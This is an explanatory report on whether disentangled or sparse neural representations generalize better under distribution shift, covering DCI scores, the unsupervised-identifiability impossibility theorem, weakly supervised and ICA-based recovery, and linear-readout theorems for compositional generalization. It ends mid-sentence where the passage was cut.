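# Do disentangled or sparse representations generalize better under distribution shift?

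## What disentangled, sparse and distribution shift mean

A neural network turns its input, say an image, into a series of lists of numbers and computes its answer from the last one. Each list is a representation of the input, and representation learning is the branch of machine learning that studies what makes one representation better than another. Since the early 2010s, many researchers have favoured representations that are disentangled, meaning that they keep different properties of the input in different parts of the list, or sparse, meaning that they describe each input with only a few nonzero numbers. Such representations are easier for people to read, and researchers also expected them to be more reliable. Networks tend to do worse on data that don't resemble their training data, but a network that keeps colour apart from shape ought to recognise a familiar shape in an unfamiliar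 colour.

Whether that expectation holds depends on which kind of tidiness one has in mind, and on how the new data differ from the old.

### An encoder and a readout

Suppose a drawing program produces pictures of a single square, ellipse or heart on a grey background, and the object's colour and horizontal position vary from picture to picture. Shape, colour and position are the factors of variation, the underlying properties that change across the data. Research datasets are often similar. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, uses the example of Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes with six factors: the object's size, shape and colour, the wall colour, the floor colour and the viewing angle.

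A model of such pictures has two parts. The encoder turns an image into a representation, which is a list of numbers called components. The readout, which many papers call a probe, turns that list into a prediction such as "this is a heart". The drawing program computes an image x = g(z) from the factor values z, the encoder computes the representation c = r(x), and the readout computes the prediction f(c).

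Researchers commonly train the encoder and the readout separately. For instance, in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues train several encoders without the factor values, then freeze each encoder and train a small network on top to predict those values. Separating the two is useful because two encoders can keep the same information but arrange it very differently. A simple readout may not work with both arrangements, even if a flexible one does.

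### Disentangled and entangled representations

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) points out that no formal definition of disentanglement is widely accepted. The shared intuition is that a change in one factor should change one component of the representation. If an image shows a heart, for example, moving the heart to the right should change one number, and changing its color should change a different one. In an entangled representation, single components mix several factors.

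Let h be the object's hue and p its position. The list (h, p) is disentangled, but (h + p, h − p) is entangled because moving the object changes both entries. Both lists contain the same information, since half the sum of the entangled entries is h and half their difference is p.

Some researchers would call that second list disentangled too. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) describes a looser definition from earlier work, which only requires each factor to have its own direction, at right angles to the others. The list (h + p, h − p) meets this definition because changing hue moves it along (1, 1) and changing position moves it along the perpendicular direction (1, −1). Gutheil and colleagues require individual neurons, or sets of neurons, that each stand for one value of one factor.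 Most methods in the survey by Wang and colleagues also follow a component-by-component definition, which is the usual sense of the word.

The survey also covers a more mathematical definition, which starts from transformations instead of properties. Sliding the object and repainting it are separate transformations, and a representation is disentangled if each transformation changes only its own part of the list. A part can contain several numbers. This suits a factor like hue, which is circular and so awkward to represent with one number.

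A disentangled representation separates factors such as shape and colour, while an invariant one discards some of them. For example, a colour-invariant shape detector gives the same output whatever the colour because it discards colour information. In *Representation Learning*, the review that gave the field much of its vocabulary, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) argued against discarding information too early, because one rarely knows in advance which factors a later task will need. They recommended separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical.

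*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) describes a causal representation as one whose components match the variables that causally generate the data, together with the causal links among them.

### Four meanings of sparse

"Sparse" is a looser word still, and papers that use it may be talking about quite different objects.

"Sparse" can describe a network with few connections. Its designers either build it that way or prune it, which means deleting connections during or after training.

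Sparsity can describe the activity of units. Bengio and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of all possible factors matters for any one input, so they suggest features that are zero most of the time. Different inputs then activate different small subsets of units.

"Sparse" can describe a decomposition that researchers compute after a model is trained. Nearly all the units of a large language model may be active at once, but a second network, a sparse autoencoder, can represent their activity as a few active features from a very large set.

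"Sparse" can also describe the readout, the formula that recovers a factor from the representation. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) considers a representation disentangled if a simple, ideally linear, formula recovers each factor and "only depends on a few elements of the representation".

None of these properties guarantees the others, and sparse activity in particular is not the same as disentanglement. Suppose a set of pictures combines three shapes, three colours and ten positions, and each of the 90 combinations has its own unit. Exactly one unit is active for each picture, which is as sparse as activity can get. But no single unit represents red, so a readout for red has to combine 30 units, and a combination absent from training may have no unit. A list with one number each for shape, hue and position is perfectly disentangled, and a readout for hue needs only one component.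 Its activity is dense, though, because all three numbers can be non-zero for every picture.

### Kinds of distribution shift

The training images follow some probability distribution over factor values. If the images a model meets later follow a different one, that difference is a distribution shift. The later images are then out-of-distribution, or OOD; images from the original distribution are in-distribution. Five kinds of shift come up again and again:

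| Shift | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Broken correlation | Red squares, yellow ellipses, blue hearts | Every shape in every colour |
| New combinations | Every shape and every colour, but no red hearts | Red hearts |
| Values between those in training | Objects near the left and right edges | Objects in the middle |
| Values beyond those in training | Objects in the left half | Objects in the right half |
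| Wholly new variation | Sharp pictures | Blurred pictures |

The example of the broken correlation comes from *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025). This is usually called a spurious correlation, which *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) defines as a link between two attributes that holds in the training data but not in the test data. A model trained on those pictures can identify the shape from the colour without making any training errors.

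Schott and colleagues call the next three composition, interpolation and extrapolation. Success on composition is also called compositional generalization. In composition, every shape and every colour appeared in training, but not in the combinations used for testing.

The categories overlap. If every heart in training is blue, a red heart is both a broken correlation and a new combination. The strength of the correlation also matters. If only 95% of hearts are blue, the training data contain a few red ones, which give a learner at least some evidence that colour and shape are separate.

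In the first four rows, only the factor values change and the drawing program stays the same. Blur changes how those values turn into pixels, and a representation with components for shape, colour and position has no component for it. Schott and colleagues keep the drawing process fixed in their tests because they want to know whether a model has learned how familiar factors work, not whether it tolerates noise.

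Shifts also differ in which part of the model they affect. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example in which the encoder is trained on images of red or blue objects, but the readout only on images of red ones. A test on blue objects, called OOD1, is out of distribution only for the readout. The components of the representation should still mean what they meant before, so a mistake suggests a fault in the readout. A test on objects of any other color, called OOD2, is out of distribution for both, so the encoder may have scrambled the representation before the readout received it. OOD2 also includes another of the paper's settings, training on simulated pictures of a robot and testing on photographs of the real one.

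### Scoring disentanglement

To test whether more disentangled models do better under any of these shifts, researchers need a numerical measure of disentanglement. One of the most common is the DCI score, which Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed in 2018. DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which are three separate measures, but "the DCI score" normally means the disentanglement measure alone.

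Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, set out the calculation. Train a readout to predict each known factor from the components, and record how much each component contributes to predicting each factor. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), these importances come from boosted decision trees, which fit many small trees one after another to 10,000 training examples. Then take one component and rescale its importances so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting shares P₁ to P_K, where K is the number of factors. The component's score is

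D = 1 − H, where H = −(P₁ log P₁ + … + P_K log P_K), with logarithms to base K.

H is the entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The logarithm's base is chosen so that the maximum of H is 1.

If a component has importance 0.9 for shape and 0.1 for colour, its entropy is 0.137 (shape) + 0.332 (colour) = 0.469, and it scores 1 − 0.469 = 0.531. A component that is equally important for both factors has entropy 1 and scores 0, and one that matters for only one factor has entropy 0 and scores 1. The score of the whole representation is the average of the component scores, weighted by how much each component matters for prediction, so a component that no prediction uses has zero weight.

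A score of 0.531 may seem low for a component that is nine-tenths about shape. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to the use of entropy for roughly this reason. It argues that a component should score high if it reflects one factor well and the rest equally poorly, and it constructs such a case that scores only 0.6. A middling DCI score can therefore come from a representation that is more disentangled than the score suggests.

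A representation can also score low and still contain all the information about the factors. The list (h + p, h − p) scores 0 because each entry matters equally for hue and position, but a linear readout recovers both factors exactly. Eastwood and colleagues use a mixture like this to argue that researchers should also measure how easy a representation is to use.

Several components can encode the same factor and still get a perfect disentanglement score. If two of four components encode colour equally, and encode nothing else, both score 1. Completeness measures how concentrated each factor is among the components, so colour scores only 0.5 on it.

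All of this requires the true factor values for every image, which researchers seldom have unless the images were drawn by a program or taken with a controlled camera rig.

### The argument for structure

The case for disentangled representations goes back to an assumption about how data is generated. Bengio and colleagues thought a learner should assume, among other general assumptions, that several separate factors generate the data, and that what it learns about one factor "generalizes in many configurations of the other factors". For example, what it learns about the shape of a red heart also applies to a green one.

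A learner that handles factors one at a time might need far fewer examples than one that treats every combination as a separate case. Six factors with ten values each have only sixty individual values but form a million combinations, and the second kind of learner needs examples of a good share of those combinations.

In the running example, someone labels a few hundred pictures "heart" or "not heart", all of them showing red objects on the left. With a disentangled encoder, the shape component alone is enough to determine the label, so the readout can put all its weight on it. A green heart on the right changes the colour and position components but not the shape component, so the readout still labels it "heart".

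The entangled list (h + p, h − p) shows what can go wrong. Suppose the task is to report hue, h, and every training object is at position p = 0. Both entries then equal h, so a readout that copies either entry or averages the two is perfect in training. Once objects move, only the average still works, and copying the first entry gives an error of p. Choosing the readout that uses the fewest entries would therefore give a wrong answer here, but the right one with the list (h, p). This is a good reason to want disentangled representations and sparse readouts together.

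*Deep Learning of Representations* also argues that separating the factors can reduce the number of labelled examples needed for a new task. Such a task usually depends on one or a few factors, so the readout can quickly find the relevant components.

Schölkopf and colleagues put the argument in causal terms. They view any real distribution as the product of several independent mechanisms, and their sparse mechanism shift hypothesis supposes that a small shift usually changes only a few of them. Their example is weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both. A model that represents the distribution of altitude separately from its effect on temperature can reuse what it learned about the effect and relearn only the distribution. If the model instead represents the distribution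 of temperature and how temperature predicts altitude, both parts change between countries.

For the most part this remained a motivation. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) calls it "informal", which seems fair, since the argument goes through only if a number of things are true at once:

- The factors vary separately in the training data. Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, note that real data rarely oblige. If two measurements of an object rise and fall together, an encoder may well merge them into a single "size" component.
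- The encoder finds the true factors, which unlabelled data alone cannot ensure.
- The separation survives the shift. Some training methods come with a proof that they recover the true factors, but Schott and colleagues point out that such guarantees cover only the training distribution. This matters most in OOD2, where the encoder itself is on unfamiliar ground.
- Factor values turn into images in the same way as before. Blur breaks this assumption outright.
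- The shift touches only a few factors. If shape, colour and position all take new values together, separation leaves no familiar component to fall back on.
- The readout puts its weight on the right components. Disentanglement does not secure this. In a training set of red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, the colour component predicts the shape label just as well as the shape component does, and a perfectly disentangled encoder offers the readout both.
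- The readout does something sensible with new values. Separating position from everything else does not tell a readout what to do with positions further right than any in training. A decision tree, for one, gives every value past its last threshold the same answer.

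## Theory: why unlabelled data cannot reveal the true factors

Much of the disentanglement research before 2019 trained networks on images without labels for the underlying factors, and relied on the training objective to separate those factors. In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved that no such method can work for data in general, because a completely different set of factors could have produced the same images.

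### Two drawing programs, one set of images

Suppose hue and position, measured on suitable scales, are two independent standard normal variables z₁ and z₂, meaning that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new variables:

w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

On a graph, the point (w₁, w₂) is the point (z₁, z₂) turned 45 degrees about the origin. The density of the original pair is

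p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Turning the point leaves that distance alone, since w₁² + w₂² = z₁² + z₂². So w₁ and w₂ have the same density, and they too are independent standard normal variables.

The original drawing program computes x = g(z₁, z₂). A second program could take w₁ and w₂ as its settings, convert them to z₁ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and z₂ = (w₂ − w₁)/√2, and draw the same picture. If both programs receive random standard normal settings, they produce any given image with the same probability. But apart from scale, w₁ and w₂ are the difference and the sum of hue and position, the same entangled pair as before. An encoder that outputs (z₁, z₂) is therefore disentangled only if the first program made the images, and we cannot tell from the images whether it did.

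Hue and position are real properties and w₁ and w₂ are contrived, but people know this from experience with objects, not from the distribution of the images.

### The general theorem

Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues extends this to two or more independent continuous factors. If z has the density p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d), with d > 1, then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f from the set of possible factor values to itself such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere for every i and j. This derivative condition means that a change in any one factor changes every component of f(z).

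Simple rotation works for normal variables because their cloud of points is round. Two uniform variables fill a square, and a square turned by 45 degrees is a diamond, which anyone could tell apart from the original. The proof avoids this with a detour:

1. Replace each factor value with its percentile, which gives independent uniform variables.
2. Replace each percentile with the standard normal value at that percentile.
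3. Rotate or reflect the result, using a matrix with no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

Suppose hue and position are uniform between 0 and 1, and a picture has hue 0.84 and position 0.5. The matching normal values are 1 and 0. The 45-degree rotation turns them into 0.71 and 0.71, which correspond to the percentiles 0.76 and 0.76. If only the hue changes, dropping to 0.5, the same steps give 0.5 and 0.5, so both components move. Infinitely many matrices would work in step 3, so there are infinitely many such functions.

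Discrete factors such as shape fall outside the theorem, but a similar trick works when all combinations are equally common. For example, if three shapes and three colours are each numbered from 0 to 2, we can replace shape and colour with shape + colour and shape + 2 × colour, both modulo 3. The two new factors are also uniform and independent, but each depends on both shape and colour.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even an infinite sample cannot separate the rival explanations, because they all imply the same distribution of the data. An inductive bias, a built-in preference of the method for some solutions over others, can help if it happens to suit the data. The theorem rules out a method that works on arbitrary data, but a particular network trained on a particular set of images could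 still tend to settle on hue and position.

### The older result behind it

Statisticians had known of the problem for decades. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the theory of independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from their mixtures. If the mixing is linear and the sources don't follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), ICA can recover them except for their order and scale. Roughly speaking, a sum of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA can search for the combinations of the mixtures that are least Gaussian.

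This no longer holds when the mixing is nonlinear. The review credits Darmois with a 1952 construction that works for any two variables x₁ and x₂. It computes the percentile of x₂ among cases with the same value of x₁. This percentile is uniformly distributed whatever the value of x₁, so it is independent of x₁. x₁ can therefore be mistaken for an independent source, and by the same reasoning so can almost any mixture of x₁ and x₂.

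Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the argument in 1999. In *Publications*, his annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen describes the solution as "highly non-unique" and adds that the 1999 paper also proposed a restriction that makes it unique. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this work and present their explicit construction, in which every factor mixes with every other, as their new contribution.

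### Twelve thousand models

An impossibility theorem about arbitrary data might not matter much if the usual methods worked on the usual images. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained over 12,000 models, combining six methods, six strengths of each method's penalty, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. (A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.)

All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder turns an image into a short list of slightly noisy numbers, and a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the list. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and also pushes the list towards a fixed distribution, usually independent standard normals. Each variant changes the training to further encourage a compact or statistically independent list. But rotating a list of independent standard normals leaves its distribution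 unchanged, so any success in finding the true factors has to come from elsewhere in the set-up, such as the architecture or the form of the noise.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. The seed had enough effect that a run with a poor setting often beat a run with a good one.

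The researchers also could not identify the good runs without labels. Training quantities such as the reconstruction error had no consistent relationship with disentanglement. They also tried choosing settings on one dataset, where the factors were known, and using them on another. The resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one 59.3% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

The study also tested whether disentanglement reduces the need for labelled examples. For each encoder, the researchers trained readouts to predict the factors, then divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000. Encoders with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The ratio is a crude measure, since a representation that is bad at both sample sizes can still have a high ratio. The longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of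 Disentangled Representations*, reports that this happened with some models. It also reports an exception on Shapes3D, where more disentangled models did better with few examples when the readout consisted of boosted trees.

This study is best read as evidence about the unsupervised methods of 2017 and 2018, though it is sometimes taken to show that disentanglement itself is useless. Its models were not reliably disentangled, as Locatello and colleagues say themselves, and the journal version cites later work that found benefits for abstract visual reasoning and fairness. More importantly for this report, the training and test images came from the same distribution, so the experiments did not test distribution shift. Researchers soon turned to methods that were given more information.

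### Ways around the theorem

The extra information can be modest. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of images that differ in only some of their factors, such as two nearby frames of a video. Nobody labels the factors or records which of them changed.

The 45-degree example shows why pairs help. If two pictures differ only in hue, one setting has changed in the first program, but both have changed in the second. Knowing that exactly one factor changes in each pair therefore rules out the second program.

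Their theorem assumes quite a lot:

- The factors are continuous and independent, and all have the same distribution.
- The number of factors that change is fixed and known.
- The set of shared factors varies enough from pair to pair that any one factor can be the only overlap between two such sets.
- The drawing process is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
- The learner has unlimited pairs and matches their distribution exactly.

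It then recovers the factors up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each. In practice the researchers relaxed the second assumption. Their method compares the encoder's outputs for the two images component by component, treats the components that differ least as shared, and averages them. They trained more than 15,000 models on five datasets and reliably learned disentangled representations, without using disentanglement scores to choose among runs. However, the image pairs were artificial. As *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) describes, they drew factor values for one image and then redrew some of them for its partner. This guarantees the sparse changes that the method needs, which real video may not have.

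Some comparisons between images are not enough to reveal the true factors. In *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017) studied labels that name the single factor that changed between two images. They proved that images with the same value of a factor may still get different codes for it. An encoder might number the hues of hearts in one order and the hues of squares in another. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) shows how to prevent this. Training on pairs that share only their hue forces the hue component to mean the same thing in every image. Adding pairs that differ only in hue keeps the other factors out of that component.

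Another way to identify the true factors is to use an auxiliary variable, an observed quantity that affects how the factors are distributed, such as the time of recording or a class label. Suppose the pictures come in batches, and in one batch hue has variance 4 while position has variance 1. The covariance of the rotated variables in that batch is (Var z₁ − Var z₂)/2 = 1.5, so w₁ and w₂ are no longer independent, although the true factors still are.

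*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) turns this idea into a theorem and a training method. A network learns to distinguish observations paired with their real auxiliary values from observations paired with shuffled ones. With infinite data and smooth, invertible functions, its hidden units recover the factors up to a separate transformation of each.

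The theorem requires the factors to be independent given the auxiliary value, and the auxiliary value to affect them strongly and in varied ways. With n factors, there must be at least 2n + 1 sufficiently different auxiliary values, so six factors require thirteen. Hyvärinen and colleagues concede that this requirement of strong and varied effects is the only assumption that is neither weak nor natural. Gaussian factors that change only in mean and variance are too simple to satisfy it, so the batches above do not meet the theorem's conditions, even though they rule out the 45-degree rotation.

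Interventions, in which an experimenter sets or disturbs a factor directly, can also help reveal the true factors. Locatello and colleagues model their image pairs as interventions on a random subset of factors. In their 2023 review, Hyvärinen and colleagues treat data from different interventions like data from different time segments. This approach requires knowing which condition each observation came from, and the conditions must differ enough.

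Another way to identify the factors is to assume sparsity. One can assume that each factor influences only a few of the observed variables, a restriction on the drawing process that the review also lists. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes many labelled tasks, each depending on only a few factors. A task that depends on hue alone needs one weight on (z₁, z₂) but two on (w₁, w₂), since z₁ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2. An encoder that lets every task's readout be as sparse as the task itself must therefore separate the factors. The factors may be correlated, unlike in the theorem on image pairs. However, this approach requires labels, and its theorem also requires infinitely many tasks that vary enough in which factors they use and how they use them.

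### Where the guarantees stop

Each of these theorems describes a learner that fits its training distribution perfectly. If every training object is in the left half of the picture, two encoders can give the same outputs for all such pictures and satisfy the theorem equally well, yet give completely different outputs for objects on the right. Ruling this out requires a further assumption about how the encoder behaves outside its training data.

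The guarantee does cover some shifts. Lachapelle and colleagues let the frequency of different images vary from task to task, as long as the set of possible images stays the same, and their conclusion covers every image in that set. If 95% of the hearts in training are blue and the rest are red, an encoder that meets the conditions remains disentangled on a test set where half the hearts are red. With finite data, however, a real encoder may get rare images wrong because they contribute little to the training error. The guarantee also doesn't cover red hearts if no heart in training was red.

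### Which readouts notice a rotation

Theorem 1 concerns whether a learner can find the factors. It does not show that having them helps under a shift, or that an entangled representation will fail. In a 2023 review, Hyvärinen and colleagues still described the usefulness of identifiability in nonlinear ICA as "less understood". For one common type of readout, separating the factors makes no difference if the entangled representation is only a rotation of the separated one.

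Take a linear readout with weights θ, which computes its prediction from θ·c, where c is the representation. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty to the sum of their absolute values. Now replace c with Rc, where R is a rotation, so that RᵀR = I. The weights Rθ give the same prediction as before:

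(Rθ)·(Rc) = θᵀRᵀRc = θ·c.

They also have the same L2 penalty, because ‖Rθ‖² = θᵀRᵀRθ = ‖θ‖². Every readout of c therefore has a counterpart for Rc with the same error and the same penalty, so training on c and training on Rc produce matching readouts that give the same answer to every input. Ng (2004) proved this for logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*.

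"Every input" includes inputs from a shifted distribution, as long as the two encoders still differ only by the rotation there. An L2-penalised readout is exactly as accurate with (w₁, w₂) as with (z₁, z₂) on both familiar and unfamiliar data, even though (w₁, w₂) has the lowest possible DCI score.

An L1 penalty does depend on the axes. To recover z₁ from the disentangled list, the readout needs weights (1, 0), whose absolute values sum to 1. To recover it from the rotated list, the readout needs (0.71, 0.71), whose absolute values sum to 1.41, so the penalty is 41% higher for the same prediction. Decision trees also depend on the axes, because each split usually uses one component. A tree can decide whether z₁ is above zero with a single split on z₁. A single split on w₁ at zero is right in only 75% of cases, and further splits have to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase.

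Ng lists other learners that are unaffected by rotating the inputs, including support vector machines with most kernels and neural networks trained by backpropagation from starting weights that favour no direction. So a neural readout does not automatically benefit from aligned axes, even though it is flexible.

How much alignment can help depends on the number of irrelevant components. Ng proved that the training examples needed for L1-penalised logistic regression grow only logarithmically with that number, while those needed for any learner unaffected by rotating the inputs grow at least linearly in the worst case. In simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant feature among up to 1,000, the L1 readout's error stayed very low while the L2 readout's error approached chance. The representations in the 2019 study had only ten components, so there was much less to gain from alignment.

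Lachapelle and colleagues trained L1- and L2-penalised linear readouts on disentangled features and on linear mixtures of the same features. The L1 readout on disentangled features performed best when only 5% of the features mattered and examples were very scarce. With more examples, all four combinations performed similarly. The analysis assumes that training and test data follow the same distribution, so it shows that sparse readouts on disentangled features can learn from fewer training examples, but not that they are robust to distribution shift.

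The exception on Shapes3D is consistent with this, since the benefit appeared with boosted trees and not with logistic regression. The evidence is limited, because it comes from one dataset and encoders from separate training runs differ by more than a rotation. Still, a study's conclusion about disentanglement may depend on which readout it uses. This is a reason to compare trees with neural readouts on the same encoders, as Dittadi and colleagues did with images of a robot.

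## Theory: when structure guarantees success on new combinations

The identifiability theorems do not cover a red heart if no heart in training was red. Other theorems state conditions that guarantee success on such new combinations.

### Three pictures and a fourth

Suppose pictures come in two colours and two shapes, and an encoder represents each picture by two numbers, x and y. It places a blue square at (0, 0), a red square at (1, 0) and a blue heart at (0, 1). We train a linear readout for colour on these three pictures and then test it on a red heart.

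Many lines separate the red picture from the two blue ones, so the result depends on which line training finds. Classifiers are usually trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, which gradually approaches the line with the widest margin. This is the line farthest from the nearest picture on either side. Both blue pictures have x = 0 and the red one has x = 1, so that line is x = 0.5.

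The readout correctly labels the red heart red if the encoder places it at (1, 1), but labels it blue if the encoder places it at (0.3, 1). In the second case, the embedding still contains the colour, since the line x = 0.15 separates the two red pictures from the two blue ones. But the three training pictures provide no basis for choosing that line over x = 0.5.

The position (1, 1) equals (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (0, 0), or red square plus blue heart minus blue square. If the red heart is there, changing blue to red adds (1, 0) for either shape, and changing square to heart adds (0, 1) for either colour.

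### The theorem for linear readouts

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh turn this kind of example into a theorem. They use "concept" for a factor with a fixed list of values and "embedding" for the encoder's output. They place three requirements on a model that handles new combinations:

- Divisibility: for every combination of concept values, some region of the embedding space produces exactly that combination of answers.
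- Transferability: after training on any permitted set of combinations, the readouts classify all combinations correctly.
- Stability: training on a different permitted set leaves the readouts' probabilities unchanged for every input.

The readouts are linear and trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, and each of the k concepts has two values. The theorem holds under either of two rules about which training sets are allowed. The first allows every set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. The second allows every set made of one anchor combination and the k combinations that differ from it in a single concept. With two concepts, both rules allow any three of the four combinations. With ten concepts, there are 1,024 combinations, and a training set contains 513 of them under the first rule but only 11 under the second.

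A model that meets all three requirements must have embeddings of the form

z = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + u_k(c_k),

where cᵢ is the value of concept i and uᵢ(cᵢ) is a vector that depends on that value alone. This property is called linear factorization. The shifts that different concepts produce must also be at right angles:

(uᵢ(1) − uᵢ(0)) · (uⱼ(1) − uⱼ(0)) = 0 whenever i ≠ j.

For two concepts, this means that the four embeddings are the corners of a rectangle.

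The proof uses the fact that any picture can be the only training example of its colour, as the red square was above. A lone example always lies on the edge of the margin, where its score is +1 or −1 by convention. Stability means that all these training sets produce the same readout, so every picture must have a colour score of exactly +1 or −1. Changing the shape therefore leaves the colour score unchanged, so it moves the picture parallel to the colour boundary. The rest of the proof shows that changing the colour always moves the picture by the same vector, perpendicular to that boundary and therefore at a right angle to any change of shape.

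The result relies heavily on stability, because success on new combinations alone does not force the exact geometry. "Requires" in the paper's title is therefore a strong word. For example, if the red heart is at (0.8, 1), the four points don't form a rectangle, but readouts trained on any three pictures still classify the fourth correctly. These readouts aren't stable. Leaving out the red heart gives the colour boundary x = 0.5, while leaving out the blue square gives x = 0.4, so the two readouts disagree about a picture at x = 0.45.

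Uselis and colleagues also show that, without stability, linear readouts can classify embeddings perfectly even when the embeddings don't factorize linearly. They measure linear factorization with R², which is 1 if sums of concept vectors reproduce the embeddings perfectly. In their counterexamples, R² is as low as 0.32.

The converse also holds. If the embeddings add up in this way and the shifts are perpendicular, training on any permitted set produces the same readouts, and they are correct on every combination. By Pythagoras, a red picture and a blue one are closest when they differ only in colour, so one such pair in the training set is enough to determine the boundary between red and blue. The 2ᵏ combinations form 2ᵏ⁻¹ such pairs, so any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations contains at least one full pair.

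The paper also proves that linear readouts, however they were trained, can classify every combination only if the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are concepts. For example, the readouts for three two-valued concepts in a plane correspond to three lines, which divide it into at most seven regions, too few for the eight combinations. The bound does not grow with the number of values per concept, and six concepts with ten values each could in principle fit into six dimensions. A stricter kind of readout, which gives one fixed score to every match and another to every mismatch, would need at least 1 + 6 × 9 = 55 dimensions.

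Apart from the dimension bound, the theorem has narrow conditions. The proof covers only concepts with two values, though the paper also tests a natural extension to more. The theorem applies to linear readouts, so any nonlinear layers count as part of the encoder. It assumes the encoder stays fixed while the readouts are retrained, whereas in practice the encoder also learns from a limited set of combinations. It also requires exact agreement across every permitted training set, including the worst case, which real models can only approximate. Pretrained vision models such as CLIP, SigLIP and DINO only partly match the predicted geometry.

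### Weaker than one neuron per factor

If we rotate the four embeddings by 45 degrees, the red square moves to (0.71, 0.71) and the blue heart to (−0.71, 0.71). Both numbers now change with both colour and shape, so the DCI score can be as low as 0. The embeddings still form a rectangle, though, so the theorem's conditions hold and success on the fourth picture is still guaranteed. The guarantee also holds if a concept is spread over hundreds of neurons, as long as its shifts are perpendicular to those of the other concepts.

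However, the right angle between the factors' directions matters. Suppose red adds (1, 1) and heart adds (0, 2). The blue square is then at (0, 0), the red square at (1, 1), the blue heart at (0, 2) and the red heart at (1, 3). These embeddings are perfectly additive, but the two directions are not perpendicular. If we leave the blue heart out of training, the widest-margin boundary for colour is x + y = 1, and the readout wrongly labels the blue heart red.

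This is consistent with a proposition of Lachapelle and colleagues, which assumes that there is a unique best fit. Under that assumption, a linear readout chosen by maximum likelihood, with no penalty, makes the same predictions from any invertible linear mixture of the features, even a skewed one, as from the original features. When a line separates the training pictures perfectly, there is no best fit, because larger weights always raise the likelihood. Gradient descent then determines which readout is chosen. It tends toward wide margins, and skewing the embedding changes the margins.

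To get one component per factor, a method needs a reason to prefer particular axes, such as the sparse readouts of Lachapelle and colleagues. Their theorem concerns the encoder with the lowest average loss over all tasks when each task's readout may use no more components than the true one. If f(x) denotes the true features, every optimal encoder f̂ satisfies

f̂(x) = DP f(x),

where P reorders the components and D rescales each of them. In other words, the encoder is disentangled.

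The theorem requires infinitely many varied tasks and labels that depend on the image only through a linear function of the true features. Among tasks that use the same features, the weights in that function must vary in every direction, so a finite set of weightings is not enough. The learned encoder must be continuous, but the process that draws the image need not be invertible.

This theorem guarantees a stricter geometry than the theorem about new combinations requires, but only on the images that training covers.

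### Generators that build images from parts

Other guarantees come from assumptions about how the parts of an image combine. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, consider pictures of two sprites, small figures that each have a position, shape, size and colour. A drawing program renders each sprite on its own canvas and then overlays the canvases:

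f(z₁, z₂) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂)).

Here z₁ and z₂ are the factor values of the two sprites, φ₁ and φ₂ render the sprites, and C combines the results. The model is given C and the true factor values, and has to learn φ₁ and φ₂ to draw the picture.

The simplest C adds the two canvases pixel by pixel. Changing one sprite then has the same effect whatever the other looks like, so f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0), where 0 and 1 are two states of each sprite. This is the same arithmetic as for the fourth picture, applied to whole images instead of embeddings.

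The theorem extends the idea to other ways of combining parts. If the model matches the drawing program on the training distribution, it matches on all new combinations too, under these conditions:

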